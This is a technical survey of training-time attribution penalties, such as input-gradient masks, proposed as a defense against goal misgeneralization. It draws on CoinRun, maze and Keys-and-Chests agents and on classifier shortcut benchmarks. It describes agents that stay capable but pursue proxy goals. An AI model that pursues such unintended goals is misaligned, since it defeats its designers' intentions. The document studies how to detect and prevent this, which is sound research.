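# Penalizing reliance on spurious features during training as a defense against goal misgeneralization

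## Proxy goals, spurious features and the idea of a penalty

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays capable under new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It is possible because training rarely determines which goal a system learns. Two goals can earn the same reward in training and lead to different behavior only when conditions change. If the designers intended one of them, the other is a proxy goal.

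In one proposed defense, designers mark the properties of the input that a system should not depend on, compute a score for how much it depends on them, and add that score to the loss, which training minimizes. The idea comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into categories. Whether it also works against goal misgeneralization depends on how closely a classifier that uses the wrong feature resembles an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

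### Capable behavior toward the wrong goal

Most demonstrations of the failure use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a program (the agent) to increase the numerical reward it earns by acting in an environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations in deep neural networks and defined the failure. An agent trains on a reward function R, and then some aspect of the environment changes. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent now earns little of R because its behavior, though still capable, appears to maximize a different reward function R′.

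An agent can also fail after a change because its skills no longer work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes both failures in one agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know in advance, in a 3D world full of obstacles. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skillfully and was penalized repeatedly, even though its inputs included its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random.

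The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for reaching the right sphere next. That separates goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward, where the designers write down something other than what they want. A system with a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores well on that reward, whereas, as Langosco and colleagues point out, a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward used to train it. A system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

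To distinguish capable behavior from broken behavior, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. The path has probability p_agt(τ) under a mixture of goal-directed agents, each pursuing some reward function, and p_dev(τ) under a mixture of "devices", policies that optimize nothing. Goal misgeneralization means that test reward is low and that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The test worked on artificial paths through a small grid world. Paths to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. For paths that imitated a loss of capability, the values were 72 and 69, which implied a probability of only 0.07 that an agent had produced them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

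Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to perform the task well, and its behavior is consistent with a goal if that behavior can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, after the change, the model could still do the intended task but does another one instead. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. For example, it applies to a language model that had seen ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown variables, and then, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, first asked the user for the value of 6.

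### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin, which ends the level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent from screen pixels on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent avoided the hazards as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

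The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to improve generalization greatly, and larger shares helped more. Because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch a coin by accident, the researchers also measured how often a fully misgeneralizing agent would miss the coin, by treating the coin as invisible. Even the agent trained only with coins at the far right missed somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior.

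Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, using ten training runs with different random seeds. Their agent, trained with the coin at the end of the level, earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin attracted it little, if at all. They also found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level, so training need not cover every coin position.

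A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why so few altered levels should matter. Let α be the share of training levels on which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior, and scale the total reward on a level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each level where the goals differ and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible score, and α ≤ ε, then it may stop at this one. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it can't be used to predict which policy training will find. In CoinRun, altering 2% of the levels happened to be enough to change the policy that training found.

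Designers who can add such levels have little need for a penalty. The case for a penalty is strongest when they know or suspect which feature is misleading but cannot produce the examples that would expose it. Shah and colleagues explain that relying on training data is difficult because someone has to anticipate, before deployment, every relevant way the world might vary.

### Mazes, keys, and two proxies in one agent

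A maze game gave a similar result, but the proxy was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and at test time it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

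In a second maze, the agent could identify the goal by either color or shape. It trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in random positions, and was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. In mazes where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), which suggests that it preferred color over shape.

Later work by Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, undercuts that reading. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so they removed this difference and trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. Yellow is a mixture of the image's red and green channels, and the agents had apparently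 learned to find the goal through one channel or the other, more or less arbitrarily. Agents that differed only in their random seed could end up with different preferences.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, find the opposite tendency, with shape driving agents' choices more strongly than color. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colors, some of them on two goals in sequence, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Proxy goals can therefore be coherent and measurable even when nobody could have predicted which feature an agent would follow, which is a difficulty for a method that requires designers to name the feature in advance.

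Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game involves a different sort of proxy. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

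One agent can also learn more than one proxy goal. The training algorithm in these experiments uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward, which guides the actor's learning. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An actor with the same proxy goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, away from the states that the critic rated highest.

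### Why training finds proxies

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise, the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail altogether when something changes. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but they are not sufficient, because the agent might still learn the intended goal.

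Whether an agent learns the proxy or the intended goal depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. A proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or features that the network's design favors. It may also be denser, so that the agent gets feedback on it more often. For example, an agent collects keys more often than it opens chests, and in the training levels collecting a key nearly always leads to opening a chest. The paper compares the situation to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures that care a great deal about food and love.

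Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, list the loss function among the sources of inductive bias. The usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. A penalty can counter this by increasing the loss when the network relies on that predictor.

### Spurious features

The same pattern occurs in classifiers. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in training but not after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on. A core feature predicts the right answer both before and after the shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting the input x into a core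 part xᶜ and a spurious part xˢ. If y is the correct label, p(xᶜ | y) is the same in training and test data, but p(xˢ | y) is not.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a toy task, classifying images as stars or moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network classified new images of this kind very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all solve the training task, so testing on data of the same kind cannot show which one a network uses. One less artificial case is a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

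Ordinary training minimizes average error on the training data, regardless of which features reduce it. Worst-group accuracy shows how badly this can go. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides a dataset into groups, one for each combination of correct label and spurious feature, and reports accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The paper's Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The table gives the paper's test results for ordinary training on Waterbirds and two other datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of sentence pairs.

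| Dataset | What the model predicts | Spurious feature | Training examples (smallest group) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 (56) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 (1,387) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | 206,175 (1,521) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

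Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, not far below the 2% of altered levels that helped so much in CoinRun, but these rare examples were not enough to prevent the failure. The networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images, even in the worst group, so they had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that generalized to new ones. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) allows for a harder case, in which some groups never occur in training. The original CoinRun setup, with every coin at the right end, is an example.

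Shah and colleagues regard such classifier faults as goal misgeneralization. In their view, a skin-lesion classifier that responds to the rulers in photographs of malignant lesions has the goal of detecting rulers. They cite an attempt to correct a similar fault by penalizing a model's explanations. Others see a looser connection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization, which concerns shortcut reward functions, from shortcut learning, which concerns shortcut policies. Langosco and colleagues add that capability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier, whereas in reinforcement learning capability roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment works, and goal to knowing what earns reward.

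### Measuring what a model uses

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output would change if the feature changed. We can measure this directly by changing the feature and observing the output, as in the invisible coin experiment, but this requires edited inputs. An attribution is an estimate that is easier to obtain. It scores how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to an output.

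The simplest attribution is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel. This amounts to approximating the network as a linear function around one image and reading off the weights. If the derivative for a pixel is large, a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Computing all the derivatives takes a single backward pass through the network.

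Because the gradient is local, it can miss a feature that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero although x produced the entire change. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to x:

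IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. In general, these attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heat map, 14 × 14 cells for some common networks, of the image regions that support a class. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still record where in the image something was found, and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values.

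### The defense as four claims

An attribution penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the attribution given to marked features. A mask is an annotation that marks the parts of the input the model should not use. The penalty can prevent goal misgeneralization only if four claims hold.

1. Designers can name the spurious features. In CoinRun they would have had to notice, before any test with moved coins, that the coin always lies beside the end wall, and then mark the wall. That mask fits the critic's proxy goal. It fits the actor's less well, since "keep moving right" corresponds to no particular patch of the screen.

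2. Attribution measures reliance on those features. Langosco and colleagues computed input gradients for the CoinRun critic and found large values on the end wall and occasionally on the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. From these maps alone they could not rule out that the coin was somewhat important. It took the comparison of images with and without a coin to show that its effect was insignificant.

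3. Lowering attribution lowers reliance. Training pushes down the score itself, by whatever change to the network does so most easily. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) already has a zero input gradient at x = 2 while its output depends on nothing but x. A network could meet a penalty on input gradients in the same way, by becoming flat around the training examples while it goes on using the marked feature.

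4. Lower reliance yields the intended goal. A network that can no longer use the wall may settle on some other proxy that nobody marked. Features and goals can also come apart altogether. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents that play the video game Pong may appear to track the ball while in fact using the opponent's behavior as a proxy for it. Such an agent relies on a spurious feature and may still have the right goal, winning points. The agent in Keys and Chests is the reverse case. It has a wrong goal, but keys are no spurious feature that designers could simply mask, because an agent that took no account of them could not open a single chest.

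## The basic penalty on input gradients

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the simplest form of the attribution penalty, which uses the input gradient as the attribution. One of its motivating cases was a model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma raises the risk, but hospitals had given patients with asthma better care. Their outcomes in the data were therefore good, and training on more data of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake.

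Ross and colleagues reasoned that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, constraining the explanation to fit expert knowledge should also bring the behavior closer to that knowledge. This argument assumes that a feature's attribution measures how much the model relies on it, and that lowering the attribution lowers the reliance.

### The loss, term by term

Suppose that each training example n has input features xₙⱼ and belongs to one of K classes. The network gives each class k a probability ŷₙₖ, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask entry Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for parameters θ that minimize

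L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Each example adds the negative log of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class.

The middle term is the penalty. For each example, it sums the log-probabilities of all classes, differentiates the sum with respect to every input feature, drops the derivatives of unmarked features and squares the rest. The constant λ₁ sets the penalty's strength. An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so designers can annotate only part of a dataset.

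The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and so makes the output vary more smoothly with the input. Ross and colleagues used a small value, λ₂ = 0.0001. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that the method depends on heavy weight decay, because a gradient at one training point reveals little about nearby points unless the function is smooth. But heavy weight decay also makes core features harder to learn, because it applies to them as well as to spurious ones.

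Summing the log probabilities over classes keeps the penalty strong where the network is confident. With two classes, the network computes a score z and converts it into a probability p for one of them. The derivative of p with respect to a feature is p(1 − p) times the derivative of z. If the network is 99% certain, that factor is about 0.01, so a penalty on p itself would nearly vanish even if the marked feature drove the score. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of z, and at 99% certainty that factor has a size of 0.98. However, the summed penalty is zero at p = 0.5, whichever features the network uses.

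Ross and colleagues chose this form mostly because log-probabilities worked best in practice and summing them was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class. In a follow-up, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez call the gradient of this sum "certainty sensitivity", since it measures how a feature changes the network's certainty, and report that penalizing it sometimes destabilized training. Using the sum also saves computation, because penalizing the gradient of each class output separately multiplies the computation by the number of classes, according to *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019).

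### Why it shrinks gradients, and only softly

A designer could instead mark the relevant features and require large gradients there. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. In many models they should be small for inputs far from the decision boundary. For example, a clearly written 7 remains a 7 if one of its pixels gets a little darker. The gradient for an irrelevant feature, by contrast, should always be zero.

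Another option is to delete the marked features from the input, but human masks may be imprecise. When a mask covers part of a digit by mistake, a network trained with a soft penalty can still use those pixels if they reduce the cross-entropy by more than they add to the penalty. For the same reason, the network will still use real shortcuts to some extent if they reduce the cross-entropy enough.

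The mask can also differ between examples, which matters when a feature is irrelevant only in some contexts or when a shortcut appears in different places in different images. Because the method uses derivatives, researchers don't have to decide what an image without the shortcut would look like, as they would if they edited the inputs.

If A is zero everywhere, the penalty disappears. If A is one everywhere, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every input feature, which is close to a method that Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun published in 1992 to improve generalization. The selective mask was new in 2017.

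### A worked example with two features

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show what the penalty does and what it costs. Let the target y have mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature is y plus independent noise of variance 0.25, and the spurious feature equals y exactly during training. The model multiplies the core feature by w₁ and the spurious feature by w₂, and adds the results. Its mean squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25w₁², where the last part comes from the noise. The input gradient for the spurious feature is simply w₂, so training with the penalty minimizes

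(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25w₁² + λw₂²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 1 − w₁ − w₂ = 0.25w₁ = λw₂, so w₁ = 4λ/(5λ + 1) and w₂ = 1/(5λ + 1).

If the spurious feature flips sign after training, so that it equals −y, the model predicts (w₁ − w₂)y, apart from noise.

| λ | Core weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ | Training error | Prediction after the flip | Error after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
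| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −y | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.5y | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.76y | 0.21 |
| Spurious feature deleted | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.8y | 0.20 |

Ordinary training puts all the weight on the spurious feature because that feature predicts the label perfectly in training, so the model gets every answer wrong after the flip. Setting λ = 1 prevents most of these errors. The spurious weight keeps shrinking as λ grows but never reaches zero.

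The penalty raises training error because the spurious feature contained information about y that the noisy core feature lacks, and the penalized model has to do without it. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how often the spurious feature is misleading after training. If it flips in a fraction q of later cases, the ordinary model has an average error of 4q, and the model with λ = 10 has an error of about 0.19 + 0.02q. The penalized model is better when q exceeds about 5% and worse below that.

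The penalty raises training error only because the core feature is noisy. If the core feature also equaled y exactly, any weights that add up to 1 would give zero training error, and even a tiny penalty would select w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for linear models in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. If some solution with the lowest possible task loss ignores the marked feature, then a penalty of any positive strength leaves only such solutions. CoinRun resembles this case in one respect, since an agent can ignore the end wall without losing training reward.

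The mask is essential. If we penalize both weights equally, by adding w₁² + w₂² to the loss in the noisy version, the weights become 0.29 and 0.36, and the prediction after the flip is −0.07y. This model relies less on both features but still relies more on the spurious one. For a linear model, an equal penalty is ridge regression, a standard form of weight decay. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) compares an unmasked gradient penalty on a neural network to ridge regression on the network's local linear approximation.

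### The original tests

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They built the shortcuts into the data, so they knew exactly where to put the masks.

Decoy MNIST adds a 4 × 4 gray square to a randomly chosen corner of each image in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. In training, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the shade alone is enough to identify the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. On the original digits, the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing. With the squares added, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. When the researchers marked the squares and penalized the network's input gradients there, test accuracy returned to about the level of the clean baseline. The penalty should reduce training accuracy only slightly here, since the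 digits alone allow 98%.

When Ghitu and colleagues later reran this test, the penalty raised average accuracy across groups from 63.9% to 92.2%, and worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%. The worst group therefore remained about 7 percentage points below the average.

The Iris-Cancer dataset tests reliance more directly. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, which gave 100 examples with 34 features, four of them from the flowers. Either set helps predict the class. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits, but only 81% when the researchers removed the iris features from the test set. When they applied the penalty to the iris features during training, accuracy was almost the same with or without those features at test time. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the iris features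 as well as the gradient.

A third dataset contains 5 × 5 images in four colors, and either of two rules separates its classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all have the same color and the three pixels in the top middle all have different colors. In the other class, neither is true. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalizing the corners made it switch to the other rule. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, it used a mixture of both, much like the intermediate weights in the linear example.

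The switch required masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every minibatch (the small set of examples used for one training step) included some of them. This is plausible because, with 50 masks among some 20,000 examples and 256 examples per batch, about half of randomly drawn batches would contain no mask, and the network could return to relying on the corners during those steps. A small number of masks does not always work this well. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments on Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy under this loss fell quickly as they removed masks, although they also reduced weight decay in proportion.

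Masks can reduce the training data a network needs, depending on which rule they leave available. When Ross and colleagues penalized everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training. When they penalized only the corners, accuracy was lower than without a penalty until the dataset was large enough. The researchers suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. Penalizing an easy shortcut can therefore increase the data needed, even when the intended rule is perfectly accurate.

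These are favorable conditions for the method, with small networks, simple shortcuts and exact masks, and the same loss later failed on chest X-rays.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Designers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. In the linear example, validation error would be lowest at λ = 0, where the model's error after the flip is highest.

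Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. In their experiments this usually meant λ₁ = 1,000, and being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy. If λ₁ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing.

The rule is a heuristic, and in the linear example its result depends on when one compares the two terms. If training starts with both weights at 0.1, the error and the penalty are initially equal at λ ≈ 64, and a model trained with that value predicts 0.79y after the flip. At the end of training, the terms are equal at λ = 0.2, and a model trained with that value predicts −0.1y, which still has the wrong sign. Ross and colleagues use the initial values in their plot. They also confirmed the rule with test data free of the shortcut, which a designer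 in this situation lacks. Even a few examples in which the shortcut fails would be a better guide to choosing λ.

### The cost of differentiating a gradient

Ordinary training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. Here the loss itself contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate twice. Drucker and Le Cun called this double backpropagation. One training step goes as follows:

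1. A forward pass computes the class probabilities.
2. A backward pass computes the derivatives of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the input. The software records this calculation so that it can differentiate it later.
3. The software squares the masked derivatives, adds them up, and adds the result to the rest of the loss.
4. A second backward pass goes through everything recorded so far and produces the derivatives with respect to the parameters.

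Fel and colleagues explain that the procedure never constructs the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, which would be far too large for a neural network. They also derive the update for a ReLU network with a single output score and one marked input direction. It has the same structure as an ordinary training update, except that the marked direction replaces the data in the forward pass, and the size of the update is proportional to the current attribution. The penalty therefore has the most effect on examples where the network is most sensitive to the marked feature, and almost none where the gradient is already near zero.

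Ross and Doshi-Velez measured how much an unmasked version of the penalty slowed the training of small image networks. Each batch took slightly more than twice as long, and the networks seemed to need more steps to converge. Some software also lacked second derivatives for certain operations. They considered the extra time manageable, and noted that adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs, took about three times as long as ordinary training.

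Memory is a bigger problem for transformers, the networks behind large language models. Their central operation, attention, compares each token of a text with the others, and a widely used efficient implementation called FlashAttention does not support differentiating its backward pass. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) report in *FlashBoB* that a standard PyTorch implementation ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens for a single attention layer on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Their implementation computes the exact second derivatives for 262,144 tokens on the same hardware. On complete models, it runs training steps that need second derivatives 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the best exact alternative.

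Another way to reduce computation is forward-mode differentiation, which computes the derivative along one chosen direction during the forward pass and so removes one of the two backward passes. This suits a penalty on a single direction, but a mask that covers 16 pixels would need 16 such derivatives, whereas one backward pass gives all of them. Training through a forward-mode derivative also doubles the activation memory per layer, according to a derivation in *OMP* (2025).

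### Searching for other models without masks

When designers don't know which features to mark, they can use a search that Ross and colleagues call find-another-explanation. They first train a network with no mask. For each training example, they then mark the features whose gradients are at least some fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one, and train a new network with these features penalized. They add the new network's most important features to the mask and repeat until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing. This produces a set of models that use different features, and an expert picks the one that relies on the most sensible features.

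On the color images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top-middle pixels. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected, because no third rule exists. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored test accuracy to the clean baseline without anyone marking the gray squares, but some of the last networks in the series began to use the squares again. On Iris-Cancer, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first. The results were less clear on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the most important words changed from one network to the next and test accuracy was unstable.

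The search can fail when a network uses several features at once. Ross's thesis gives an example with two features, where one class has positive values of both and the other has negative values of both, so either feature alone can separate the classes. But the first network typically learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features, so the search marks both, and the next network has no feature left to use. This can be fixed by training two networks together and penalizing the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, and with it the two networks learned one feature each.

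Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, developed this remedy into a method for training ensembles of networks whose combined predictions should stay accurate under a distribution shift. They trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average example and tested on the other half. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Their method reached 0.96 on radar data, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for five other ways of building an ensemble, and 0.96 on mushroom data, compared with 0.91 to 0.94. On the three other datasets it was about level with the best alternative.

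## Deciding which features are spurious

The penalty affects only features marked as spurious, so designers must decide before training which features to mark. No statistical test can make this decision for them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed research on the subject and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or caused harm.

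These criteria can conflict. The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk would stay accurate as long as hospital practice stayed the same, but it would be dangerous in a system that decides who gets extra care. An image of a burning match is a milder case. The flame is spurious by one common criterion because it is not part of the matchstick, but Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) point out in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* that the flame is useful evidence when its brightness hides the match.

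Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the class. Singla and colleagues found a feature, probably mountains, that is spurious for the classes ski and marmot but core for valley and volcano. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature "harmful" only if it alone can make a classifier predict a class. For example, a bird feeder can make a classifier label a picture of bees as a hummingbird. It makes sense to mark harmful features first.

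### Forms of marking and their cost

The simplest way to specify a spurious feature is with a mask over pixels or words, as in the original tests. Someone has to draw a mask for each example, unless the shortcut always appears in the same place. A mask can only mark a feature's location, so it can't single out the texture of an object or the gender of a face.

A label for the shortcut, such as "water background", takes less work and can describe features that have no location. The penalty can't act on a label directly, but designers can train a second model to predict the label, then penalize the main model for using the second model's internal features. This method requires examples in which the shortcut and the correct answer disagree. If every training image of one class is green and every image of the other is red, the color label duplicates the class label.

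Designers can also name concepts, such as "has a beak", and train a model that first predicts the concepts and then uses them to predict the answer. They can exempt the concepts they trust from the penalty. Someone must label the concepts in the training data, and the method cannot represent a concept that nobody has named.

Another model can make the masks. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) start with an image classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes, because its neurons often respond to things that people recognize. For each class, they select the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute most to the class score. Five crowd workers look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, along with heat maps highlighting where it responds, and judge whether it responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them choose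 a separate object or the background, the neuron counts as spurious for that class. Its heat maps then serve as masks on many images that no worker has seen.

Singla and colleagues extended this to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Workers gave about 50,000 answers, half to classify neurons and half to check the heat maps, which produced more than a million masks. They confirmed that the heat maps consistently showed the same thing for 96% of the core features and 87% of the spurious ones. The list is incomplete, however. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the lower-ranked of the five neurons, which suggests that inspecting more neurons would reveal others. They also warn that the method may miss signals without a location, such as gender or race.

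Designers can mark the core region instead of the shortcuts and penalize reliance on everything outside it. This covers a shortcut in the background even if nobody has thought of it, but it also discards useful context such as the flame. When Singla and colleagues applied a gradient penalty in this way, accuracy on images with noise outside the core region rose from 52.0% to 54.4%, not much more than the variation between training runs. Adding noise to those regions during training as well raised accuracy to 63.9%.

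### Marking a core feature by mistake

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyze what happens when designers cannot tell core features from shortcuts and penalize both. In their causal setup, an outcome Y has two sets of causes: known concepts C, which experts have identified, and unknown concepts U, which nobody has measured. Shortcuts S correlate with Y in training but do not cause it. A pretrained network extracts U and S from the input together, with no indication of which is which. The true relationship and the model are both linear:

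Y = β_c·C + β_u·U + noise

Ŷ = b_c·C + b_u·U + b_s·S

Ideally, training would find the true weights for C and U and set b_s to zero. As in the earlier linear example, a squared penalty on b_u and b_s is a gradient penalty. Here, the mask mistakenly includes U.

The paper compares several penalties. L1 adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. EYE ("expert yielded estimates") combines the two to favor known concepts. Causal effect regularization is an L2 penalty that is stronger for features with a smaller estimated effect on Y.

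According to the paper's Proposition 1, L1 and EYE can increase the weight on the shortcut, while L2 and causal effect regularization can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. L1 can do this, for example, when U and S are identical in training. Predictions then depend only on the sum of their weights, and the L1 penalty is the same however two positive weights divide that sum. Training with L1 can therefore give all the weight to S, even if a model without the penalty would have divided it equally. With EYE, reducing the weight on C can lower the penalty, and the model may then need larger weights on U and S to fit the data.

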